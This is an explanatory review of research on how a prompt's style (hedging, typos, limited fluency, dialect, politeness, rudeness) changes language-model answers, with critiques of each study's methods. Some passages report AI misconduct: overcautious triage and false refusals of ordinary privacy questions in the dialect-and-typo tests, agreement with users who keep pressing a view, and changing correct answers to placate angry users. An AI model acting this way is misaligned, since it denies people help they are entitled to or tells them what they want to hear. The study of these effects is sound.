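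The researchers also analysed only the cases where the physicians' verdict stayed the same, to rule out rewrites that had changed the case. GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% with hedged wording. This shows that models can change their advice even when the physicians' verdict doesn't change. It can't show that physicians are steadier in general, because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians were consistent.

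The errors also no longer lean mainly towards too little care. *Sense and Sensitivity* found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that rewriting the patients' messages often increased this tendency. In one case, a patient with an upset stomach blamed a spicy lunch. All five models said that no test was needed, but when the message included a few hedges such as "might" and "possibly", all five recommended one. Hedging had the opposite effect for a cancer patient with a week of painful swallowing. Four of the models no longer advised a visit or a test, though the physicians still wanted both.

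### Evidence from newer models

None of those five models was among the leading models of 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests with the original nine alterations on models that were. Related studies have tested newer models, but each changed something other than spelling or tone.

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether the way patients frame a question affects the answers of eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked either whether a treatment works or whether it doesn't work, and gave the model the same summaries of clinical trials each time. Another model judged what each answer implied about the treatment's effect. The two answers agreed 76.2% of the time when the researchers asked the positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when they asked one positive and one negative question.

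Framing made a difference of about 4 points, while nearly a quarter of the answer pairs disagreed even when the question was identical. In four-turn conversations where the user kept pressing the same view, the gap grew to almost 8 points (78.4% against 70.7%). A patient who repeatedly says a treatment doesn't work is expressing an opinion as well as using a certain style, so this result partly reflects models agreeing with their users.

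The same study found no significant difference between technical and plain wording, such as "womb cancer" for "uterine carcinosarcoma". Yun and colleagues suggest that the trial summaries may have helped, because the model received the same technical material either way. They did not test typos, dialect or emotional language.

*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), a November study based on 115,200 model calls, reported that patients' register (the level and manner of their speech, such as everyday or clinical wording) did not change the diagnosis. It was an equivalence study, designed to show that any difference is negligibly small, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one. The paper contrasts this with an earlier 2026 result from Omar and colleagues, who reported that patients' communication style changed an AI agent's advice. It notes that their systems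 held conversations with patients, which may limit how far that result applies. Both findings could be correct, because a model can give the same diagnosis for both versions of a message but different advice on whether the patient should come in.

Recent chatbots also seem to err heavily on the side of caution, at least in psychiatry. In one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots recommended care that was too urgent in 39.6% of cases and not urgent enough in 1.4%. The results were almost the same whether Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 had written the patients' messages, although two AI models may write more like each other than like a frightened person. Because the chatbots so rarely recommended too little care, the harm that worried the MIT group in 2025 may now be less common, and unnecessary visits may be more common.

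### When style is evidence

All of these comparisons assume that style should make no difference, but a doctor may learn something from how a patient writes. Garbled sentences from someone who normally writes clearly could be a sign of a stroke or low blood sugar, and fear can be a symptom as well as a reaction to one. If $f$ stands for the facts in a message and $s$ for its style, the odds that the problem is serious are

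$$\frac{P(\text{serious} \mid f, s)}{P(\text{minor} \mid f, s)} = \frac{P(\text{serious} \mid f)}{P(\text{minor} \mid f)} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{serious}, f)}{P(s \mid \text{minor}, f)}.$$

Suppose that 1 in 100 headaches of a certain description has a dangerous cause, and that garbled typing is five times as common among patients with those headaches as among the rest. A garbled message then raises the probability of a dangerous cause from 1% to almost 5%, which could justify seeing the patient at once. If garbled typing is equally common in both groups, the probability stays at 1% and the style should not affect the advice.

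In the MIT experiments, a program or a model added the style to messages regardless of the diagnosis, so style carried no information about illness. Because the tested model cannot detect this, it may respond to a link between style and illness that exists in real messages, and the test will count that response as an error. The experiments therefore show that models use style, but not whether this would help or harm real patients.

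This objection is much weaker for some alterations than for others. It is hard to think of an illness that adds stray line breaks. The direction of the 2025 results is also hard to defend. If garbled or frightened writing is a warning sign, it should lead to more care, but several of the alterations led to less. Style is a questionable reason to reduce care even where it does predict something. Dramatic people may exaggerate their symptoms, and a doctor who assumes so will often be right, but the mistakes affect ill people who happen to talk that way. The MIT group chose its alterations with such patients in mind.

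Hedging is the hardest case because it can change what a message reports as well as its tone. Someone who writes "I think I've developed a rash" may be unsure whether it is a rash. In the swallowing example, the rewrite changed "difficulty swallowing" to "some difficulty swallowing", which sounds milder. The physicians still wanted to see the patient, so the models were probably wrong, but they were responding to more than tone.

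Real patients also differ in which facts they mention. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which tests models in simulated consultations, one patient with low health literacy talked about eating too much salt, and the model suggested general stomach complaints. A better-informed version of the same patient stressed rapid weight gain and swelling, which led the model to ask the right question about breathlessness. The model's answers differed partly because it received different information, though it could have done better by asking the first patient more questions.

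### What a test must hold fixed

To tell a justified change from an error, a test has to keep everything except the style the same, most obviously the clinical facts. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for medical AI, requires its everyday-language rewrites to keep every condition, number and qualifier, and automatically rejects any that don't. Yet one of its examples replaces a reduced eGFR, a laboratory measure of kidney function, with "kidneys not great", which loses the fact that a test had found the problem.

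| Hold fixed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Symptoms, their severity and the patient's certainty about them | A hedge makes the symptom itself sound milder or doubtful |
| The question the patient asks | "Does it work?" and "Does it not work?" express different beliefs |
| The model's instructions and the form of the answer | Different tasks or answer formats produce changes that look like effects of style |
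| The amount of random variation | A change that would have happened anyway counts as an effect of style |
| The standard for a correct answer | Physicians judge only the original, so a justified response to the rewrite counts as an error |

Physicians' verdicts vary randomly, as models' outputs do. *The Medium is the Message* measured this variation in models by running the original messages a second time. A study of physicians could do the same by having a second group read the original messages, then comparing how often the two groups disagree with how often verdicts differ between the originals and the rewrites. *Sense and Sensitivity* had different physicians read the rewrites but had no second group read the originals, so it is unclear how many of the changed verdicts were due to style.

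To find out whether style is legitimate evidence, researchers would need a different kind of study, using real messages from patients whose eventual diagnoses are known. They could then check whether typos or anxious wording predict serious illness after accounting for the stated symptoms. They should also record whether the model asks a follow-up question, which the yes-or-no format of all three MIT studies does not capture. When a patient's message is garbled or sounds frightened, asking what is wrong will often be better than guessing from the style.

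## Prompts in non-native English and other varieties of writing

The medical tests used random typos and stray spaces to imitate the writing of patients with limited English. People who write in a second language do misspell words, but they may also leave out articles, choose vaguer words or order their points in a way that confuses English readers. Researchers have to vary these features separately to find out which ones affect a model's answer.

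In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to do this for writing tasks, such as drafting an email. Their dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English versions of requests that real users typed to chatbots in Chinese.

### Separating the parts of fluency

The researchers kept only the first message of each conversation. They then had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, translate the messages into English at chosen levels of skill. The levels come from a marking scheme for learners' essays, which scores five qualities from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent):

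- content (how relevant and well developed the ideas are)
- organisation (sequence, coherence and paragraphs)
- vocabulary (range and choice of words)
- language use (grammar and sentence construction)
- mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting)

The instructions could specify any combination, such as excellent vocabulary with very poor mechanics. When all five were at level 1, one request began "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". In the most fluent version, the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

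Thirty-four open-weight models, with about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, each answered the same 5,000 prompts. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, also judged every answer, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge was given a clean reference translation instead of the prompt the model had answered, so that clumsy English could not bias it against the answer.

### Errors stay behind, thin writing carries over

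An automatic checker found no systematic rise in spelling or grammar errors in the models' replies when the prompt was less fluent. In the programming tests described earlier, by contrast, models reproduced stray spaces from the prompt in their own code. The results may differ because those models were completing a file, whereas here they were answering someone, and post-training gives the assistant a strong habit of writing correct prose.

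Prompts with better content, organisation and vocabulary, however, tended to get answers that scored higher on the same marking scheme. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as style mirroring. If they are right, someone who asks for help because their English is limited gets a more limited text back.

The evidence for mirroring is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It comes from three models (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B), none of which is among the 34. The analysis also did not adjust for task type or prompt length. A request for a two-line birthday message has little content, and a good answer to it also has little content, whether or not the model mirrors its users.

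Oddly, better grammar and mechanics in the prompt also went with lower writing scores for the answer. A likely reason is that the five scores rise and fall together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects and can even reverse a sign. The result probably doesn't mean that good spelling makes a model write worse. The researchers left organisation out of their analysis of overall quality in the 34 models because the other variables predicted more than 80% of its variation, but they kept it in the analysis of mirroring.

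### How much quality the answers lose

For the 34 models, the researchers fitted a linear model of answer quality $Q$:

$$Q = a + \sum_{k=1}^{4} b_k x_k + s \log_{10} N + \text{controls}.$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the prompt's scores for content, vocabulary, language use and mechanics, $b_k$ is the effect of a one-point rise in $x_k$, and $N$ is the size of the answering model. The controls are prompt length, answer length and model family. A one-point rise in one of the four scores raised quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

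The lowest and highest levels are three points apart, so the linear model predicts a gain of $3 \times 0.04 = 0.12$ to $3 \times 0.14 = 0.42$ points from raising a single quality from lowest to highest. The smallest of the four coefficients is 0.04, the largest is 0.14 and the other two lie in between, so their sum is between 0.26 and 0.46. Raising all four qualities together would therefore add about 0.8 to 1.4 points, which could turn an "average" answer into a "good" one. This assumes that each step matters equally and that the effects do not overlap, but the researchers tested neither assumption.

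For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.21 points. Improving one quality from 1 to 4 could therefore raise the score as much as making the model a hundred times larger. This may reflect the judge's limits more than the importance of fluency, because a judge with 27 billion parameters may miss much of what makes a larger model's answer better. That would make size look less important than it is.

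The researchers also took pairs of real Chinese requests with nearly the same meaning, translated the two requests in each pair at different levels, and compared the answers. They used the same three models as in the mirroring analysis.

| Quality of the prompt | Effect on how well the answer is written (3 models) | Effect on overall quality (34 models) | Effect on overall quality in matched pairs (3 models) |
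|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Positive | Positive, larger | Positive |
| Organisation | Positive | Left out | Near zero |
| Vocabulary | Positive | Positive, smaller | Positive |
| Language use | Negative | Positive, smaller | Negative |
| Mechanics | Negative | Positive, larger | Positive |

Poor organisation in the prompt affected how the answer was written but apparently not its overall quality. Grammar also seems to matter less than many learners might fear. Mechanical errors did matter, although the models did not copy them. Their effect fits the research on typos in exact-answer tests, where misspelt words made questions harder to read.

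The pattern varied by task. Grammar and mechanics had little effect on the answers to translation requests, and fiction prompts with a richer vocabulary got slightly worse answers.

### Whether the weaker prompts asked for the same thing

Content was one of the most influential qualities, and it is also the hardest to separate from the request. At level 1, the translator had to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". For example, if a user wants to invite a colleague to lunch on Friday, the level-1 version might mention only a lunch. The model then can't include the day, but the judge, which has the full reference translation, may lower the score because it is missing. The lower score would reflect a loss of information that would affect a human assistant as well.

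People who checked 100 of the translations found little sign of this. They rated how well the meaning had survived at 4.13 out of 5 on average, and the rating hardly depended on the intended level of content (a correlation of −0.11). A serious loss at the bottom level should have produced a clear positive correlation. Some individual translations could still have been bad despite the high average. At the top level, a translator told to supply "specific, relevant details" may also invent some.

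The regression appears to use the scores a judge gave the finished prompts, not the levels the researchers assigned. Most of the levels were assigned at random, so they are very unlikely to have correlated with each other as closely as the scores in the analysis did. This matters because a judged content score partly reflects what the original user wanted. Some requests are detailed in any language, and detailed requests may be easier to answer well. The matched pairs reduce this problem, and content still had a positive effect there.

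The judge of answer quality had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two human raters, who agreed fairly well with each other. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 170,000 answers, but a consistent bias would remain if, for example, the judge gave higher scores to answers in polished, wordy English whether or not the user needed them. The fluency judge's average scores for 656 essays by real learners had a weaker correlation, 0.47, with the writers' official proficiency levels.

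No learner wrote any of the prompts in FABLE. A model told to write badly may make mistakes that a Chinese speaker never would and miss typical ones, and speakers of Spanish or Arabic make different mistakes. FABLE also tested only the first reply. A user who gets a thin draft can ask for more detail and may end up with an equally good text. Zhou and colleagues reply that the extra rounds take time and effort that a fluent user doesn't need to spend. They have a point, but the measured gap is still best understood as a worse starting position.

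### Mirroring between people and models

People adapt their speech to whoever they are talking to, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this accommodation. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper on language style matching by Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau as evidence that language models do it too.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured the effect in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. For any feature $t$, such as the use of a negative word, the score for speaker $B$ replying to speaker $A$ is

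$$\mathrm{Conv}(B \to A, t) = P(b^t = 1 \mid a^t = 1) - P(b^t = 1),$$

where $a^t$ and $b^t$ are 1 if the message contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if half of ChatGPT's replies contained a negative word, but 71% did when the user had just used one, the score would be 0.21. That was ChatGPT's actual score for negation in English, while users replying to ChatGPT scored 0.08.

Across all the grammatical words Blevins counted, including pronouns, articles and prepositions, ChatGPT scored 0.068 and its users 0.035. The difference was greater for common nouns, where ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. People talking to other people scored 0.10 to 0.13 for nouns, so users picked up ChatGPT's nouns about as much as they would another person's, but ChatGPT picked up theirs far more than a person would.

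Some of the gap in nouns probably comes from the content of the conversation rather than from style. An answer to a question about a visa has to use the word "visa", but the user's next message may just be "make it shorter". In the technical support chats that Blevins used for comparison, the people giving help matched nouns no more than the people asking for it, so being the helper does not fully explain the gap. However, ChatGPT's long replies do give it more room to repeat the user's words.

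ChatGPT's mirroring was present from the start of a conversation. It then mostly stayed level, though it rose in some languages and fell in others. This resembles the finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended largely on the latest message.

That study used only conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may mirror less. In an earlier study, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins and others, 2025), sixteen models wrote the next turn in existing human dialogues. The models often matched the style of the dialogue more closely than the original speaker had, but instruction-tuned models did so less than base models, and larger models less than smaller ones. Mirroring therefore seems to come from pretraining, and assistant training seems to weaken it.

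Whether mirroring is useful depends largely on who will read the answer. When the user is the reader, the style of the question is a reasonable clue to what they will understand. A learner who asks in simple English how a mortgage works is probably better off with an answer in simple words, and someone who calls a machine part "the spinny bit" may be confused by an answer that uses only its technical name. But an employer will judge an applicant by their application letter, so the applicant's limited vocabulary is a poor guide to how the letter should sound. Mirroring is especially likely to do harm in FABLE's tasks because they were all writing tasks, many of them with a reader other than the user.

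It is also unclear how much users notice when a model matches their style. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compared users' judgements of stylistic similarity with those of outside raters and concluded that the two capture different things. A model could measurably copy a user's wording without the user feeling that it writes like them.

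### Rewriting benchmarks in many voices

FABLE varies how well a prompt is written according to one marking scheme. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models to imitate how different kinds of people might write. It combined each of 100 short character descriptions, such as a taxi driver switching to electric cars, with twelve attributes covering age, education, native language and gender or sexual identity. Two open-weight models rewrote the questions of three benchmarks in the voices of the resulting 1,200 personas, and ten models answered the rewritten questions.

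The benchmarks were CoQA (short answers about a passage), CosmosQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and DS-1000 (data-science programming). To guard against lost information, the researchers had a model check whether the correct answers still followed from each rewritten text, and they discarded the texts that failed. They also rewrote the questions in Standard American English to separate the effect of a voice from the effect of machine rewording.

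Scores for the best and worst quarters of the personas differed by 20 on CoQA, 11 on CosmosQA and 28 on DS-1000. The paper reports these as percentage points, but they look like relative changes. In its own example, Qwen 3 32B fell from 18% to 12% on DS-1000, which is 6 points, or a third of the score, and from 78% to 73% on CosmosQA. The effect is real but smaller than a 28-point drop.

Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Between 7% and 20% of personas did that badly on any one benchmark, so if the benchmarks were unrelated, only about one to three personas would be expected to do so on all three. Nine of the fourteen were described as having less than a high-school education and four as elderly. The fourteen personas' texts had simpler sentences and more hedging, while the best personas wrote more academically and technically,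 with more nouns.

As in FABLE, models did worse on plain, thin wording even without spelling or grammar errors, which the rewriting rules were supposed to exclude. The models also did worse on the same voices, at least on CoQA, where their results across personas had a correlation of 0.84. On CosmosQA, the correlation was only 0.07, so their rankings of the voices were almost unrelated.

CoQA's scoring may exaggerate the effect, because it compares the model's answer with a reference answer based on the original wording. In one rewritten passage, a neighbour's iPad became "a tablet". A model that answered "a tablet" would be right about the text it had read but could lose marks for not matching "iPad". CosmosQA, which is multiple-choice and so doesn't have this problem, showed the smallest differences.

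The personas also show how a language model portrays people with little schooling, and that portrayal may be a caricature. Truong and colleagues say they make no claim about how any real group writes.

### Dialect and the danger of caricature

Caricature is an even greater risk in tests of dialect. Lacalamita (2026), in *PARSE*, a master's thesis at York University in Canada, compared three kinds of change to a prompt. Fixed rules altered the grammar, a program added typos, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote the text in African American Vernacular English, Indian English or the slang of "Gen Z" (people born from about the late 1990s). The thesis tested Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), DeepSeek 7B and also GPT-4o-mini, all of which are small and now dated.

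In one of the two tasks, the models judged whether it is acceptable to share information about a student, such as telling a librarian about a student's attendance record. The task had 1,411 questions, each with a five-point scale from strongly unacceptable to strongly acceptable. The table gives the average change in rating. It omits DeepSeek, which gave no usable rating for 85% of the unaltered questions.

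| Change to the question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linking verb left out ("student performing poorly") | +0.06 | +0.44 |
| Prepositions left out | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Typos | −0.23 | −0.98 |
| Indian English | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| Gen Z slang | −0.51 | −1.43 |
| African American Vernacular English | −0.67 | −1.40 |

Lacalamita suggests that models fall back on a cautious answer when a prompt departs from standard English. The typo results support this, because a program added the typos without changing the question. (The typos were severe, altering about 60% of the characters in each affected word.)

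The slang results have a simpler explanation. The rewriting procedure fixed the wording for who shares what with whom and under what condition, but it let the verb change. In one example, GPT-4o-mini replaced "share" with "spill the tea on", which means to gossip about. Gossiping about a student's attendance is less acceptable than sharing the record, so a lower rating is the right response.

The rule-based grammar changes are a cleaner test, and their effects were mostly small. Leaving out the linking verb, a well-known feature of African American English, slightly raised the ratings, while the full rewrite lowered them sharply. The two results are compatible because the full rewrite changes far more of the text, but much of the drop may come from GPT-4o-mini's choice of words. Lacalamita therefore treats the dialect results as an upper bound on the effect of a change in style, not as a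 measure of how the models treat real speakers.

Dialect and typos together also led to more refusals than either did alone. Llama 3.2 failed to give a usable rating for 0.6% of the questions in African American English and 19% of the standard questions with typos. With both changes, it failed on 45%. Nearly all of the additional failures were false refusals, in which the model treated a question about privacy as a request to violate someone's privacy.

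The other task was to recommend ten films. Typos made the models recommend more famous films. When stray spaces broke up the words, Llama 3.2 recommended films with about five times as many user votes on the film database IMDb. For GPT-4o-mini, the increase was about 16%. Grammar changes made much less difference, at most 5% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Llama. A model that can interpret only part of a request seems to default to popular films. Users would struggle to notice this, because a list of well-loved films looks like a good answer.

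Research involving speakers of different varieties of English gives a stronger reason for concern. Lacalamita reviews work by Ryan and colleagues, who tested how well models could work out the intentions of American, Nigerian and Indian English speakers in a dialogue. The gap between the varieties grew from about 1% before the models were tuned to human preferences to as much as 17.1% afterwards, because tuning improved performance in all three but most in American English. Mire and colleagues found that the reward models used in such training give lower scores to answers in African American English than to equivalent answers in standard English. This bias concerns how the assistant writes, so it could teach a model to avoid a dialect without making it worse at understanding people who use it.

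## Polite, rude and emotional prompts

Adding "please" or an insult to a question doesn't make the question harder to read. Tone is therefore a cleaner way than typos or dialect to test whether models respond to a user's manner. Published findings conflict. Impolite prompts led to worse results in a 2024 study and better results in a 2025 one, and in 2026 the effect depended on the model. Much of the conflict comes from small tests, and some of it from differences in how extreme the wording was.

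### Early results in both directions

In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. They expected rude prompts to cause mistakes, stronger bias and missing information, and the best level of politeness to vary with each language's customs. Impolite prompts often got worse results, and the best level differed between languages. Excessive flattery did not reliably help.

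*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) quotes results for GPT-4 that hardly fit that summary. The model's accuracy was 76.47% with the rudest prompt and 75.82% with the politest. The largest gap was between two neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale, at 73.86% and 79.09%. Neighbouring levels should give similar scores if politeness itself affects accuracy, so the exact wording of each prompt probably mattered more. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B did make more mistakes with the rudest prompt, which included "Answer this question you scumbag!" Across the other seven levels, GPT-3.5's scores stayed within about 3 points of each other and Llama 2 70B's within about 6, in no consistent order.

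Dobariya and Kumar had ChatGPT's Deep Research feature write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, history and science, with answers. They made five versions of each question: a neutral one with nothing added, and four that opened with a phrase to set the tone. A very polite version might begin with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one with "Hey gofer, figure this out." GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each version ten times and could reply only with a letter.

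In Dobariya and Kumar's first *Mind Your Tone* paper, GPT-4o did better as prompts got ruder. The pattern disappeared when they reran a 50-question test in February 2026 for a follow-up with the same title (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026).

| Tone | GPT-4o accuracy, 2025 (%) | GPT-4o accuracy, February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 |
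| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 |

The gap between very polite and very rude prompts shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in 2025 (p = 0.0024) but significantly better in 2026 (p = 0.023). OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in the meantime, but significant results in opposite directions also suggest a problem with the test.

### What fifty questions can detect

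Dobariya and Kumar used a paired t-test on the ten runs. If $\bar{d}$ is the average difference in score between two tones and $s_d$ is how much that difference varies from run to run, then

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{10}}.$$

GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers every time. In 2025, its best and worst runs in any one tone were only one or two questions apart. That makes $s_d$ tiny and $t$ large, even when scores differ very little between tones. The test can show that GPT-4o would probably get a similar gap on these 50 questions the next day, but not that rudeness would help with a different 50.

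To generalise to other questions, one has to count questions instead of runs. Each is worth 2 points, so the 4-point gap amounts to two questions. Suppose, as a simplification, that a question has one fixed result in each tone. Only questions that come out right in one tone and wrong in the other tell us anything, and if tone doesn't matter, each of these is equally likely to favour either side. When $k$ questions change and all of them favour the rude version, the two-sided probability of a result this lopsided is

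$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

If two questions change, both in the same direction, $p$ is 0.5, which is no evidence of an effect. For five it is 0.0625, and for six it is 0.031, the first value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The smallest gap that could be significant is therefore six questions, or 12 points, with none changing the other way. Even if rudeness never made a correct answer wrong, the true effect would have to be about 15 points to give an 80% chance of a significant result. A real 4-point benefit would almost certainly go undetected.

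A test with more questions can detect much smaller differences between tones. With 570 questions, if changing the tone altered the result on a tenth of them, one tone would need to lead by 17 questions, or about 3 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Larger tests

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects in a multilingual version of MMLU. They used prefixes from the first *Mind Your Tone* to make neutral, very polite and very rude versions of each question. They also ran every version ten times, but averaged the runs for each question before comparing the questions, which avoids the problem with the t-test.

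Very rude prompts usually did slightly worse. In 36 comparisons between a very rude version and a politer one, the politer version scored higher in 27, the rude one scored higher in 5, and 4 were ties. The largest difference was 3.2 points, for Llama on philosophy questions. But only 4 of all 54 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, no difference reached 2 points. In the best-supported of these, Llama scored 1.9 points lower on the humanities with very rude prompts than with neutral ones (95% interval 0.7 to 3.1).

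In their follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar also ran a larger test with ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They added two more extreme tones, flattering (such as telling the model it was "never wrong") and threatening (such as "I will destroy you"). The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

| Model | Flattering (%) | Very polite (%) | Neutral (%) | Very rude (%) | Threatening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
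| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Very polite and very rude prompts gave almost the same accuracy in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Threats appeared to raise Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 1.3 points, but this result again depends on a test across runs.

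The losses in the other two models are too large to dismiss in this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers on every run, so Dobariya and Kumar had to compare its results question by question. Flattery, threats and very rude wording all lowered its accuracy significantly. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points, a net loss of about 63 of the 570 questions. That loss would be statistically significant even if the threats had changed whether the model was right on every question.

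An easy test can hide the effect of tone. GPT-5-nano was one of the two models most sensitive to tone on the harder questions, yet it scored over 99% in every tone on the 50-question set. Dobariya and Kumar took this as a sign that more advanced models are unaffected by tone, but scores that high leave little room for an effect to show.

It is less certain that tone caused these losses. The flattering and threatening prefixes were up to three sentences long, while the neutral questions had no prefix. Extra text can hurt performance even when it has no tone, as the quotation marks in *Brittlebench* did for some models. A reply that addressed the threat instead of giving a letter would presumably also have been marked wrong. Adding three neutral sentences to each question, for example about the weather, would help separate these causes.

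Dobariya and Kumar propose that a prompt's tone affects how much reasoning a model does. They suggest that a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more but diverts GPT-5-nano into checking whether the message breaks a rule. They cite a 2023 paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, which argued that emotional phrases can improve a model's answers. In their own tests, response times varied by up to 40% between tones, but those times came from Flash Lite, not from the model that threats supposedly helped. They call the reasoning modes speculative, and because they assigned a different mode to each model after seeing its scores, their explanation could fit almost any result.

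None of these models was among the best available by late 2026. In *Brittlebench*, adding an emotional phrase lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a somewhat newer model, by no more than 1.6 points on average. For most users with a factual question, saying "please" probably makes little difference to the answer.

### Americans who swear at chatbots

In November 2026, several news outlets reported that swearing at a chatbot makes it less useful. Caddy (2026) wrote in the headline of *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* that rudeness "could be making its answers worse". NEWStalk 870, a local radio site, went further in *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, telling readers that chatbots have feelings and that abuse degrades their performance.

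Searchable, an analytics company, examined 8 million messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. Its headline result was that a third of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) also led with this result. Searchable counted 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000, and men used 33% more of them than women.

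The claim about worse answers comes from a comparison of complaints. The figures come from two Searchable staff members quoted in 24 Канал's Ukrainian news report *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*.

| Outcome by the end of the conversation | Complaints with swearing (%) | Calm corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 31 | 41 |
| Not fixed | 35 | 24 |
| Neither (the remainder) | 34 | 35 |

A Taiwanese report, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), gives success rates of 24% with abuse and 35% without. These are the two "not fixed" figures in reverse order, so the report probably confused them.

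Angry complaints ended badly more often, but that doesn't show that the anger was the cause. People mostly swear after something has gone wrong. According to 葉, 52% of the hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a false answer or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. A problem that is still unsolved after three attempts is more likely to provoke swearing and also less likely to be solved on the fourth.

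This alone could produce the whole gap. As an invented example, suppose chatbots fix 60% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, however the user complains. If 52.5% of calm corrections concern easy problems, the overall success rate for calm users is

$$0.525 \times 60\% + 0.475 \times 20\% = 41\%.$$

If only 27.5% of the complaints with swearing concern easy problems, the rate for those is

$$0.275 \times 60\% + 0.725 \times 20\% = 31\%.$$

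These are Searchable's figures, although swearing has no effect at all in the example.

The two kinds of complaint probably also differ in content. "The total in row 6 should include tax" specifies what to change, and "this is f***ing useless" doesn't. The second message may get a worse answer because it lacks information, in which case deleting the swear word would not help. Users angry enough to swear may also give up sooner. If Searchable judged success from users' later messages, it could have scored the same answer differently for an angry user who went silent and a calm user who said thanks.

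An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could take real conversations up to the complaint and write two versions of the next message, with the same correction in both but swearing in only one. The model would answer both, and judges would rate the answers without knowing which message each one answered. Until someone does this, NEWStalk 870's advice to skip the preamble and state exactly what went wrong is sounder than its claim about feelings, because the advice would help even if swearing were harmless.

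### Effects on manner

A prompt's tone may affect the style of a model's reply more than its accuracy. Most of the accuracy tests could not detect changes in style, because a model that can answer only with a letter such as "B" cannot apologise, sound warm or write at length.

Length is the easiest of these to measure. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 570 questions, GPT-4o used an average of 290.6 tokens with flattering prompts and 286.3 with very polite ones, a difference of 1.5%. One unusually long run accounts for over a third of this gap. Accuracy was almost identical, at 88.6% and 88.5%. Both scores are well above the 81% in *Mind Your Tone*, probably because GPT-4o had room to write out its working. Flattery and courtesy are both friendly, so this comparison doesn't show whether insults make answers shorter.

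In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026) collected 22,500 pairs of prompts and open-ended responses in three languages, with five levels of politeness, and scored them on eight qualities, including clarity, depth, conciseness and toxicity. The effects of politeness depended on the language, the model and the earlier dialogue. As in the accuracy studies, no single tone worked best everywhere. A toxicity score would show whether models answer insults with insults, but it is a poor measure of warmth, since a cold reply can still be civil.

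Style mirroring suggests that a warm user may get a warmer reply, but Blevins measured mirroring in nouns and grammatical words, which are a poor guide to friendliness. Emotional disclosures tend to move models away from the assistant persona, and anxious wording can change medical advice. In those cases, the model may have to respond to the user's feelings too.

An apology is harder to interpret, because a model may apologise to an angry user for a mistake it did not make. If it also changes a correct answer, the user's anger has affected its accuracy as well as its manner. A good test would therefore include angry complaints about correct answers, and would record apologies and changed answers separately.

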